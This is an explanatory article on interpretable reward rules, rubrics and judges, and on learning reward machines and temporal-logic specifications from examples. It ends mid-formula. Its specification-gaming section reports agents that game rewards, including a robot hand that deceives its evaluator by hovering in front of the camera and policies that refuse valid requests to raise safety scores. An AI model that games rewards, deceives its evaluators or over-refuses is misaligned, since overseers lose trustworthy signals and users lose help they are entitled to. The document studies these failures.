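# Interpretable reward and evaluation rules for AI training: learning them from examples and testing them for exploitation

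## What is a reward or evaluation rule, and what makes it interpretable?

A reward or evaluation rule is a written standard for what counts as good behaviour in an AI system. Developers use these rules during training to compute the number that training is meant to increase, and afterwards to grade the system's behaviour. Some rules are logical formulas or short programs. Others are lists of plain-language principles, or rubrics, which are weighted criteria for judging answers, usually written for a single prompt. A person can read the conditions in all of these forms, which distinguishes a rule from a neural network trained to do the same job.

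The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. The policy π(a|s) is the system under training, treated as a probability distribution over actions a in each state s. The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each move from s to s′. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out, somebody has to program the reward, since it does not already exist in the environment.

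### Three kinds of example

A reward is often hard to program by hand, because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they define it. The alternative is to learn the reward from examples, which come in three kinds.

A demonstration is a recording of behaviour worth imitating. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations a reward function under which they would be optimal. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, or two recorded runs of an agent, with a label for the better one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, note that some algorithms train on both demonstrations and preference comparisons. A third kind of example is a single output labelled good or bad. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use a similar scheme, learning from runs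 sorted by whether they reached the goal, ended in failure, or stopped before either.

These kinds of examples can overlap. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) starts from expert demonstrations but contrasts them with runs of a random policy, using the experts' states as good examples and the random policy's states as bad ones. Still, each kind provides different information. Demonstrations alone contain no mistakes, so they don't show which departures from the expert would matter. A preference pair ranks two answers without showing whether either is good, while a good-or-bad label shows that but doesn't rank the good answers. None of them includes the reason for the verdict, and many different reward functions can fit the same examples.

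### Scores and conditions

Researchers usually use such data to train a neural reward model, a network that takes in a state or an answer and returns a single number. Nobody can look up the conditions that determine this number, so researchers have to run experiments on the network to find out what it rewards.

Michaud and colleagues did this with a very small case. Their grid world was an 11-by-11 greyscale image with a goal block in one of two corners, and the true reward fits on one line: 1 if the agent has just covered a goal block, otherwise 0. They trained a network directly on the true reward values, which is about as easy as reward learning gets, and on the training environment its outputs closely matched. They then measured which pixels the output depended on, formed a guess, and tested the guess with images they had made by hand. When they deleted the goal block altogether, the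 network returned a value close to 1. It had learned "no goal visible" in place of "goal reached", two conditions that coincide in training because an agent standing on the block hides it. Anyone comparing the two conditions in writing would have seen the difference at once. (The error did little damage in this instance. Policies trained on the wrong reward did almost as well as policies trained on the right one, even after the researchers added a second goal. The researchers expected trouble in a world containing, say, an object that removes the goals.)

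The experiments are larger with language models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a brute-force approach that gives a reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scores every token in its vocabulary as the reply, and sorts the tokens by score. A token is a word or fragment of a word, and there are about 128,000 in the vocabulary of a model built on Llama 3 and twice as many for Gemma. The resulting ranking is revealing, but it covers one question and contains only scores.

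For comparison, a robot in a maze might be required to fetch the key, then open the door, and never touch lava. In Python, this small requirement might look like this.

```python
def reward(events, past):
    if "lava" in events:
        past.add("failed")
    if "key" in events:
        past.add("key")
    if "door" in events and "key" in past and "failed" not in past:
        return 1
    return 0
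```

Here `events` holds what has just happened and `past` holds a record of what happened earlier. Getting the key and then opening the door earns 1. Opening the door first earns nothing, as does touching lava between the key and the door. The rule needs the record because opening the door is the same move every time, but its reward depends on what came before. A reward machine can express the same kind of rule without a program. It is a finite automaton, a diagram of states and arrows, that reads events and gives rewards on its transitions. In the running example of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which is structured like the maze, an agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent has coffee, then moves to a second state and gives the reward when the agent reaches the office. Breaking a decoration ends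 the episode from either state.

### The three parts of a rule

The function above receives the words "key", "door" and "lava" from other software instead of the maze itself, so a reader who understands every line of the function may know nothing about that software. It helps to split any rule into the conditions it names, the mechanism that detects whether they hold, and the way the results combine into one verdict.

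In the maze the conditions are the three events. Detection falls to a labelling function, which turns raw states into named events, and the combination is the `if` and the `and`. A rubric divides along the same lines. Its conditions are written criteria, and the detector is usually a judge, meaning a language model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion. For the combination, Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the common formula

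r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, cₖ the k-th criterion, s the score for that criterion and wₖ its weight. Whatever does the combining may be called the executor. It can be a weighted sum like this one, or a vote, a decision tree, or a judge that reads all the criteria and delivers an overall verdict.

Readable text guarantees only that a rule's conditions can be read, not that they are detected correctly. Sapora and colleagues, whose method writes rewards as code, use a grid world that stores each cell as three integers, for the type of object, its colour, and extras such as whether a door is locked. A labelling function for that world is a table lookup that anyone can check. If the robot uses a camera instead, the lookup has to become something like an image classifier, and Sapora and colleagues concede that neural networks handle pixels better. According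 to Parac and colleagues, most earlier work on learning reward machines assumed perfect detection. They replace the yes-or-no events with probabilities because detection errors otherwise lead to wrong machines. In practice, "never touch lava" means "never set off the lava detector", which is a different requirement wherever the detector errs.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that safety judges' verdicts are easily changed by rephrasing the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists position and prompt framing among the factors that earlier studies found to influence judges. Two wordings that a person would treat as the same criterion can therefore produce different rewards.

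The way criteria are combined into a verdict can be opaque too, sometimes because nobody wrote it down. Suppose a rubric asks for accuracy, brevity and politeness. One answer is only accurate, and the other is brief and polite. With equal weights, the second wins by two to one; if accuracy counts triple, the first wins by three to two. A rubric without weights permits either result, so a judge that picks a winner has added a value judgment of its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls this silent value completion and tested it in a controlled experiment with five yes-or-no criteria. Under the test's rule, an answer could win only by dominating the other, and judges were supposed to defer when criteria conflicted. Judges still picked winners that did not dominate. All 577 such picks that stayed the same when the order was changed went to the answer that met more criteria, although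 the rule banned deciding by majority count. The judges were consistent, but someone reading the rubric would have been wrong about how they decided.

### Four senses of "interpretable"

Papers on learned rewards use the word "interpretable" loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that the word had no agreed technical meaning and covered several distinct ideas, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. An interpretable rule could be one that is readable, predictable by a person, formally checkable, or faithful to the actual computation. A rule can easily have one of these four properties without the others. Anybody can read "Prefer the more helpful answer", but that rule may well lack the other three properties. A reward program of ten thousand lines is an exact account of its own computation, but no one could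 predict its output.

A rule is *readable* if a person understands what each of its conditions refers to. This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, where every part of a model has an intuitive explanation, such as a decision-tree node for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. He also warns against relying on such explanations, because the weight that a linear model puts on vaccination when it predicts flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Weights that a program has learned for a list of principles are easy to misread in the same way.

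A rule meets the stronger requirement of being *predictable* if a person can work out its verdict on a new case. Lipton calls this simulatability and denies that rule systems and decision trees are inherently interpretable in this sense, since a long enough rule list may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured this property by giving people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counting correct answers. Computing a proxy takes less effort, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that scores a reward function's interpretability by a measure such as sparsity. It seems plausible to me that people can predict a sparse reward, but a sparsity score does not test whether they can.

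A rule is *formally checkable* if a computer can establish facts about it without relying on anyone's opinion. Parac and colleagues, for example, define a reward machine as valid for a recorded run if it finishes in its accepting state when the run reached the goal, in its rejecting state when the run failed, and in neither when the run was incomplete. For a rule as small as the one for the maze, a program can check every possible case, not just recorded runs. The function distinguishes four histories (key or no key, failed or not) and eight combinations of current events, which makes thirty-two cases. However, this kind of check starts from the events, so it would miss a faulty lava detector. No comparable check exists for a criterion like "the tone is respectful".

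*Faithful* means that the text describes what produces the number. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. When a program is itself the reward function, its text always matches its combining step. A readable decision tree fitted to a neural reward model may not match the network, and Michaud and colleagues object to interpreting the network this way because it may have failure modes that the tree lacks. A rubric used by a judge carries a similar risk, because its text is only an input to a network whose verdict may rest on something else.

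Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, and that calling something "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs proof. One test they discuss is fidelity, which measures how often a readable substitute makes the same decisions as the original model. They expect that explanations that approximate a model cannot be perfectly faithful, so they call for measuring faithfulness by degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

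### Specification gaming

A rule can be interpretable in all four senses and still reward the wrong thing. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a rule as written but fails its purpose (following Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). When training produces such behaviour, it is usually called reward hacking.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes the classic example, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along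 the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Anyone could read the scoring rule in CoastRunners, and a player could have predicted the points for any given lap of the lagoon. The problem was that the rule did not reward finishing the race. The score was a proxy reward, the quantity used in training as distinct from what the designers wanted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends rewards computed by a program partly because they are hard to game, but adds that the proxy must equal the goal. In CoastRunners a program computed the reward, but the proxy differed from the goal.

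A policy can also exploit how a rule detects its conditions and how it combines their scores. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that hovered between the camera and an object so that the evaluator believed it had grasped the object. The condition was sound, but a person watching a screen could not reliably tell whether it had been met. Shan and Shao describe policies that refuse valid requests to score higher on safety, at the expense of helpfulness. This raises the total score whenever the weighted gain in safety exceeds the weighted loss in helpfulness.

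The function for the maze also has faults. Once the robot has the key, it earns another 1 each time it opens the door, so a policy could open and shut the same door until time runs out. Touching lava stops all later rewards but doesn't cancel earlier ones, so a robot that opens the door and then touches lava keeps what it has earned, even though the English sentence included the word "never". The coffee machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues avoids both faults by ending the episode when the agent reaches the office.

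## How far do examples determine the rule behind them?

Suppose a learner has to recover the maze rule from recordings of a robot that fetches the key, opens the door and avoids the lava. Even with unlimited flawless recordings, infinitely many reward functions would fit them. One gives zero reward for everything, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the robot's. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and that set includes constant rewards for every policy.

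Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this popular example overstates the problem. A constant reward explains the trip only if the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser who breaks ties arbitrarily. Under a maximum-entropy model, which assumes that people pursue reward but otherwise act as randomly as they can, someone with a constant reward would wander, so a purposeful walk to the key rules out a constant reward. How much a demonstration reveals therefore depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator.

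### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some ambiguity survives even under that model. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to rewrite a reward function without changing which policy is best. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and let

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds a state's potential, Φ(s), to the reward on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so these terms cancel. Over a whole run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every policy that starts in s₀.

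In the maze, let the potential be 5 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Picking up the key then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and every later step with the key in hand subtracts 0.5. If the robot holds the key forever, those penalties, discounted back to the pick-up, add up to exactly 4.5. Dropping the key subtracts 5, so the robot can't gain by picking it up over and over. The best policy is unchanged, but someone reading the new rule would see a large bonus for taking the key and a penalty for keeping it, and might draw the wrong conclusion about what the designers cared about. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any change other than this kind, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can spoil the best policy in some environment.

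This ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible rewards lead to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out when this happens, and found that most kinds of data suffice for computing an optimal policy in the environment that produced them. The same data may not suffice in a new environment. Suppose a lever in one building opens a door half the time and jams otherwise. A reward of 1 for either outcome averages 1 per pull, and so does a reward of 10 for opening and −8 for jamming, so no demonstration in that building can distinguish the two rewards. In a building where the lever works nine times out of ten, pulling it is worth 1 on average under the first reward and 8.2 under the second.

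Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the odds of where an action leads change between environments, rewards that fit the original data can give that action any expected value in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on where the action leads, as r(s, a, s′) does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant, again assuming a demonstrator with some randomness. Without such data, the examples don't settle which reward to use, so *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats choosing a policy for a new setting as a decision that needs its own criterion.

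### What preference pairs fix

Learning from preference pairs also requires an assumption about people, namely a model of how they choose. The usual one gives the probability that a labeller prefers run B to run A as

P(B over A) = exp(βG(B)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

where G is the return of a run and β measures how reliably the labeller picks the better one. Only the difference G(B) − G(A) affects this probability. With β = 1, a difference of 1 means that labellers prefer B 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. The learner can work backwards from such frequencies to the difference in reward.

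Returns of 1 and 0 produce the same preferences as returns of 101 and 100, so preferences don't determine the absolute level of the returns. A language model's responses are normally compared on the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the returns for each prompt without changing the preferences. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour would determine the level, because a labeller could then compare a single move with doing nothing. Comparisons between complete runs leave some potential-based shaping undetermined.

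A labeller who never errs provides less information than one who sometimes does. Suppose she always ranks A above B and B above C. Her rankings fit returns of 3, 2 and 0, which make B better than a coin flip between A and C (worth 1.5 on average), but they fit 3, 1 and 0 equally well, which make the coin flip better. If she sometimes erred, her error rates would distinguish the two cases, because she would confuse close alternatives more often than distant ones. As Skalse and colleagues warn, this relies on errors following the formula exactly and on unlimited labels for each pair, and real data meet neither condition.

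### Counting the rules that fit

So far the uncertainty has been about numbers. A written rule also has conditions, and if the class of possible rules is small enough, we can count how many sets of conditions still fit the examples after each new one is added.

If we describe each chatbot answer by ten yes/no features, such as whether it cites a source and whether it contains a list, we can write rules based on those features. For each feature, a rule can require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. The rule accepts any answer that meets all its requirements. With three options for each of ten features, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules.

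Suppose a person marks one answer as good. For each of the ten features, the rule must either ignore it or require the value this answer has, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A second good answer differs from the first in four features. The rule must ignore those four, because otherwise one of the two good answers would fail. It may still require or ignore each of the six shared features, so 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. One of these ignores every feature and accepts every answer, so no number of further good answers can eliminate it.

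A bad answer narrows the set of possible rules immediately. Suppose it matches the good answers in five of the six shared features and differs in the sixth. Only rules that require the sixth feature reject it, which leaves 32 of the 64 rules. A bad answer that differed in all six features would be much less useful, because every rule with at least one requirement would reject it. It would eliminate only the rule that accepts everything, leaving 63.

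### The brake light

If two of the six shared features always occur together in the examples, good or bad, the examples can't show which one matters. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from recordings can predict the driver's braking quite well from the light. But when the network itself drives, it doesn't brake until the light comes on, and the light doesn't come on until it brakes. An identical network without the dashboard in its input has to rely on seeing pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

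Michaud and colleagues adapt the example to reward learning, where the learner ends up rewarding braking when the light is on. In both versions, the real reason for braking is a hazard on the road. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

The car is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard control tasks and games. When they added the previous action to what the learner sees, it performed worse in all five. In the game Pong, the learner given the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the learner without it, but played worse. They report a similar pattern from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a network given the car's past positions had a better validation score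 than one without them, but covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. So testing on more recordings of the same kind does not expose a spurious condition, and may even favour it.

Preference data don't remove the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learned rewards relied on the wrong features even after large numbers of comparisons. Writing the rule out would help with the brake light, since anyone who read "reward braking when the dashboard light is on" would object. It helps less when the spurious condition sounds sensible. If every good answer in a dataset happens to cite a source, a rule that requires citations will look fine to most readers.

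### Wants and mistakes

The methods so far assume that people act well, or at least that their mistakes are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what can be inferred without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For every possible R, some planner produces exactly the observed π. For example, a chess novice who loses her queen may be trying to win and playing badly, or she may have given it up on purpose because she wants to lose.

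The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, and most of their paper is about why this fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing and carries out π by reflex.
- The person wants, at each moment, precisely the action that π prescribes, and greedily takes it.
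- The person hates every action in π and always takes the worst one available.

Given π, each of these needs only a few more lines of code. A program for the true explanation already contains π, in effect, because running p on R produces it. The absurd explanations can therefore be at most slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are shorter, since a realistic account of human bias must include a lot of detail that behaviour doesn't settle. For instance, people will pay different prices for the same goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and a full account would have to specify how much, for which goods and for whom. This argument rests on psychology, and they label it a conjecture. Even without it, simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the planner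 and the reward gives the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program.

More environments would help with the lever example, but they wouldn't help separate wants from mistakes, because both shape every new observation. Preference labels have the same problem, since choosing a label is also behaviour. Raters who favour long answers may value detail or may mistake length for quality, and their labels would be the same in both cases.

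Armstrong and Mindermann say their theorem is no reason for despair. They hope that modest assumptions about planners and rewards would make it possible to infer the rest from data. They cite work that infers preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and a method that starts from a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors. People evidently make similar inferences, since they often agree about what others want and where they went wrong. For a task like the maze, the necessary assumption is very weak. We don't need a detailed model of human psychology to reject the idea that the demonstrator was trying to stay away from the door and failing at every step. The theorem matters more when mistakes are systematic and people disagree about whether they are mistakes, as with the raters who like long answers.

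### Restricted languages and short rules

The figure of 59,049 rules already depends on a strong assumption about which rules are allowed. Ten yes/no features distinguish 1,024 possible answers, and a learner that allowed any division of these into good and bad would have to consider 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits. It could never generalise, because after any number of examples, exactly half the rules that fit them would accept any given answer the learner had not yet seen. A restricted language makes learning possible by excluding most rules in advance. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, note that researchers who learn temporal-logic formulas limit the search in the same way, for example with templates, which are formulas with blanks to fill in.

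The drawback is that the rule language may not be able to express the true rule. Suppose a good answer must either cite a source or admit uncertainty. The rules in the example cannot express "or", so after seeing one good answer of each sort, the learner must ignore both features. If it then sees a bad answer that has neither feature but is otherwise identical, no rule fits, which at least reveals the problem. If the bad answer also lacks, say, a list that both good answers had, the learner will wrongly treat the list as the requirement.

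Most methods prefer a short rule among those that fit. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward machine with the fewest states, and they accept any machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, because behaviour alone cannot tell these machines apart. On its own, this preference would tend to produce a machine with a single state, which remembers nothing. They prevent this with what they call negative examples, which are pairs of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same place. If a robot at a fork turns towards the key after one history and towards the door after another, the machine needs separate states for the two histories, so one such pair is enough to rule out a single-state machine.

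A learner that prefers short rules can leave out requirements that the examples haven't tested. After two good answers and no bad ones, the shortest rule that fits accepts everything. After the bad answer, 32 rules still fit, of which one has a single requirement, five have two and ten have three. The learner picks the rule with a single requirement, so if the true rule has two, the learner has missed one. In the maze, if no recording comes near the lava, the rule without a lava clause is shorter and fits perfectly. Conditions that guard against rare disasters are especially easy to miss in this way.

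A spurious condition may also be simpler than the real one. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward network on the game Seaquest and found that it responded mainly to the score display. The score changes when the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels instead of following the game. Their network for Breakout tracked the ball, because in that game the display updates one step too late to be useful. When they removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became noisy.

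A rule's length also depends on the vocabulary used to write it. If the vocabulary has a word for the brake light but none for "something in the road that the car might hit", the wrong rule is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that, for the same reason, their own theorem fails in a contrived programming language that abbreviates the true explanation to a single symbol. Preferring short rules is a reasonable way to break ties, provided the vocabulary was chosen carefully and the examples include near misses.

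### Choosing the next example

After the two good answers, 64 rules remained. A thousand more good answers with the same six shared features would not eliminate any of them. A learner that can ask questions can find the rule with six. Each time, it changes only one shared feature of a good answer and asks whether the result is still good. The rule requires that feature only if the answer is no. Each reply halves the number of remaining rules, so six replies leave exactly one. In the car example, the equivalent test is to turn on the brake light when the road is empty and see whether the driver brakes.

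De Haan and colleagues built a method on this idea. The expert might be responding to any subset of the n variables that the learner observes, so there are 2ⁿ candidates. They train a single network that can act on any subset, then find the situations where the candidates disagree most and ask the expert about those. On two simple control tasks, a small number of questions was enough to identify the right variables. DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner runs into, needed hundreds of questions to do as well on one task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, however, expert questions did not work, and they had to try out candidate policies and compare their scores, which requires a reward to measure. The method also needs each variable to represent one thing. When they scrambled the variables of one task together, results got worse.

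*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a way to infer reward machines by choosing questions that split the candidates as evenly as possible. In the experiment, a robot patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a 4-by-4 grid, and the learner has to work out both the machine and the labelling function. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates. The algorithm then extended the histories one step at a time, asking up to 250 questions at each step. Each question checked whether the expert's behaviour differed after two histories that were equivalent under about half of a sample of candidates. By 13 steps, 96.6 percent of trials had reached the correct machine, apart from the names of its states and labels, while random questions still left 378 candidates on average. Shehab and colleagues also prove that histories of a certain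 finite length always suffice. GRACE, which writes rewards as code, likewise collects new negative examples as it runs.

These results assume an expert who can answer whatever the learner asks. In a world of sixteen cells, Shehab and colleagues give their algorithm access to the expert's exact policy after any history. De Haan and colleagues point out that a human driver can't safely demonstrate what to do in the middle of a crash, which is one reason we need methods that don't query the expert.

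## Can rules be learned in temporal logic or as automata?

The rules over ten yes/no features judged a finished answer and could not express the order of events. The maze needs a language that can express it. Researchers have tried to learn rules from examples in two such languages, temporal logic and finite automata.

Linear temporal logic adds operators about time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). F p means "eventually p" and is true at a given step if p holds then or at some later step. G p means "always p", with G for "globally", and is true if p holds at that step and every later one. The maze task becomes

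G ¬lava ∧ F(key ∧ F door)

The formula means that the robot never touches lava, and that at some point it gets the key and, at that moment or later, opens the door. The formula is true or false of a whole run, so it avoids both faults of the Python function. Opening the door a second time gains nothing, and touching lava after opening the door makes the formula false.

Another operator, U for "until", gives a stricter version, (¬door U key) ∧ F door, in which the door has to stay shut until the robot has the key. A robot that opens the door, fetches the key and opens the door again satisfies the first formula but violates this one. The English phrase "first the key, then the door" could mean either, so anyone translating it into logic has to choose.

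### The task as a reward machine

A reward machine for the task needs four states: *start*, *has key*, *done* and *failed*. If only one event happens at a time, this table describes the whole machine.

| State | On key | On door | On lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | go to *has key*, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | go to *failed*, reward 0 |
| *has key* | stay, reward 0 | go to *done*, reward 1 | go to *failed*, reward 0 |

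The run ends when the machine reaches *done* or *failed*. If the events are door, key, door, the machine stays in *start* at the first door, moves to *has key* at the key, then moves to *done* at the second door and gives a reward of 1. If the events are key, lava, it moves to *has key* and then to *failed*, and the robot gets no reward.

An ordinary reward function r(s, a, s′) can't do this if the state contains only the robot's position. Opening the door is then the same move with or without the key, so both get the same reward. This isn't a problem if the simulator's state already lists what the robot is carrying. Otherwise, the training algorithm can add the missing information by treating the position and the machine state together as the state. Parac and colleagues' office grid has 12 × 9 = 108 positions, so two machine states in which the run continues would make 216 pairs. Storing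 the full history instead would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run.

### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use a grid of coloured tiles in which a robot must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it gets wet on a blue tile, it must step on a brown drying tile before recharging. To show a weakness of numeric rewards, they left out the water and fitted a reward to demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that maximised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. But when one recharging tile was removed from an almost identical grid, the path with the highest discounted reward went through lava. Under a formula that requires "always not red", any run through lava fails, whatever else it achieves.

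In the main experiment the robot already had the rule about lava and recharging, and had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. The candidates were 930 formulas that a small grammar generates from the four colours. With good runs only, as we have seen, the shortest rule that fits accepts everything. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues get around this by asking how often random play would satisfy each candidate. Let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy it, and q the share of runs with random actions that do. The score is

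n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

or zero if p is below q. When all five demonstrations satisfy a candidate, this reduces to 5 ln(1/q). A formula that every run satisfies then scores 0, one that half of random runs satisfy scores 3.5, and one that a hundredth of them satisfy scores 23. If one of the five demonstrations violates this last formula, its score falls to about 16, so a single mistake doesn't eliminate it.

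Random play thus takes the place of the missing bad examples. But among formulas that all the demonstrations satisfy, the strictest always scores highest, even if it is strict only by coincidence. A formula that accepted only the five recorded runs would score highest by a wide margin if the grammar could express it. The choice of grammar therefore provides much of the protection against overfitting.

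The preference for strictness also speeds up the search. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter one scores at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the other. It computed q for only 172 of the 930 candidates and took about 95 seconds. The highest-scoring formula was exactly the intended rule: whenever the robot is on yellow and has been on blue before, it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. This rule could be added to the robot's existing rule simply by joining the two with "and".

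*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) restricts the language to a template whose formulas combine conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a given order. The learner starts with a prior probability for each formula and updates it by Bayes' rule. The true probability of a demonstration depends on the demonstrator and the physics of the task, so the paper uses a substitute in which each clause in a formula doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. The penalty for a violation is large enough to cancel four demonstrations that comply. The result is a distribution over formulas, which shows how confident the learner is in each one.

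They tested this with 71 demonstrations in which six people set a real dinner table with plates, cutlery and glasses, while a motion-capture system tracked the objects and the people's wrists. The true rule was to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, put every required piece in place, and lay the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With one prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favours longer chains of subtasks, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required placing the fork before the spoon.

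Nobody had asked for that order, but people departed from it in only four recordings. Each departure cancels four recordings that kept to the order, so together they cancel only 16 of 67, and the habit looks like a requirement. Comparing with random play would hardly help, since a random order puts the fork first only half the time. Shah and colleagues note that an extra ordering constraint does not lead to incorrect behaviour. That is true of a robot that follows the formula, but grading by the formula would fail four correct table settings.

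### An automaton from one or two demonstrations

Both methods choose among formulas whose shape researchers fixed in advance. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead searches over finite automata that accept or reject a run, without a template or a fixed number of states. It generates its own bad examples.

The setting is an 8-by-8 version of the world with lava and water, where wind occasionally pushes the robot downwards. In one recording the robot slips into water, goes to a drying tile and heads off towards a recharging tile, and the recording stops before it arrives. Suppose the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge". DISS then works as follows:

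1. A planner uses the maximum-entropy model to compute how likely a robot with this goal would be to make each recorded move.
2. The detour to the drying tile turns out to be surprising, because a direct path to the recharging tile was available. DISS labels that direct path as a failure, which would make the detour sensible.
3. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of yes/no variables that meet a list of constraints, finds small automata that fit all the labels so far. DISS picks one as the next guess and repeats.

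Some of the made-up labels are wrong, so DISS sometimes goes back to an earlier set. It searches for the automaton with the lowest sum of its size and the total surprise of the demonstrations.

When DISS had the rule about lava and recharging in advance, it found a probable automaton from one incomplete recording in fewer than six rounds. In a second experiment, it had two complete recordings and no rule. Both times it learned that a wet robot must dry off before recharging. The runs took 353 and 542 seconds, mostly for planning, and DISS found more probable automata than a baseline that tried automata in order of size.

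The learned automata still differed from the true one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the grid and the planner's 15-step limit, which made some versions of the task produce the same behaviour. One or two demonstrations were enough to recover the important condition, but not the whole rule.

### Learning the machine and its labels together

All of these learners received the relevant events from a labelling function that people had written. Shehab and colleagues try to do without one. Their algorithm takes as input only which cells the robot passes through and how it acts afterwards, and must infer both the reward machine and the label of each cell.

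They turn this into a satisfiability problem. One group of yes/no variables represents whether a given label takes the machine from node i to node j, and another represents whether a given cell has a given label. The constraints require each combination of node and label to lead to exactly one node, and each cell to have exactly one label. They also require the two histories in each negative example described earlier to leave the machine in different nodes. For a machine with four nodes and four labels on a grid of sixteen cells, there are 4¹⁶ transition tables and 4¹⁶ labellings, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. The solver rules out large groups of combinations at once instead of trying each one. A separate inverse reinforcement learning step finds the rewards on the transitions.

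How long do the histories have to be? Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of

|S| × u²

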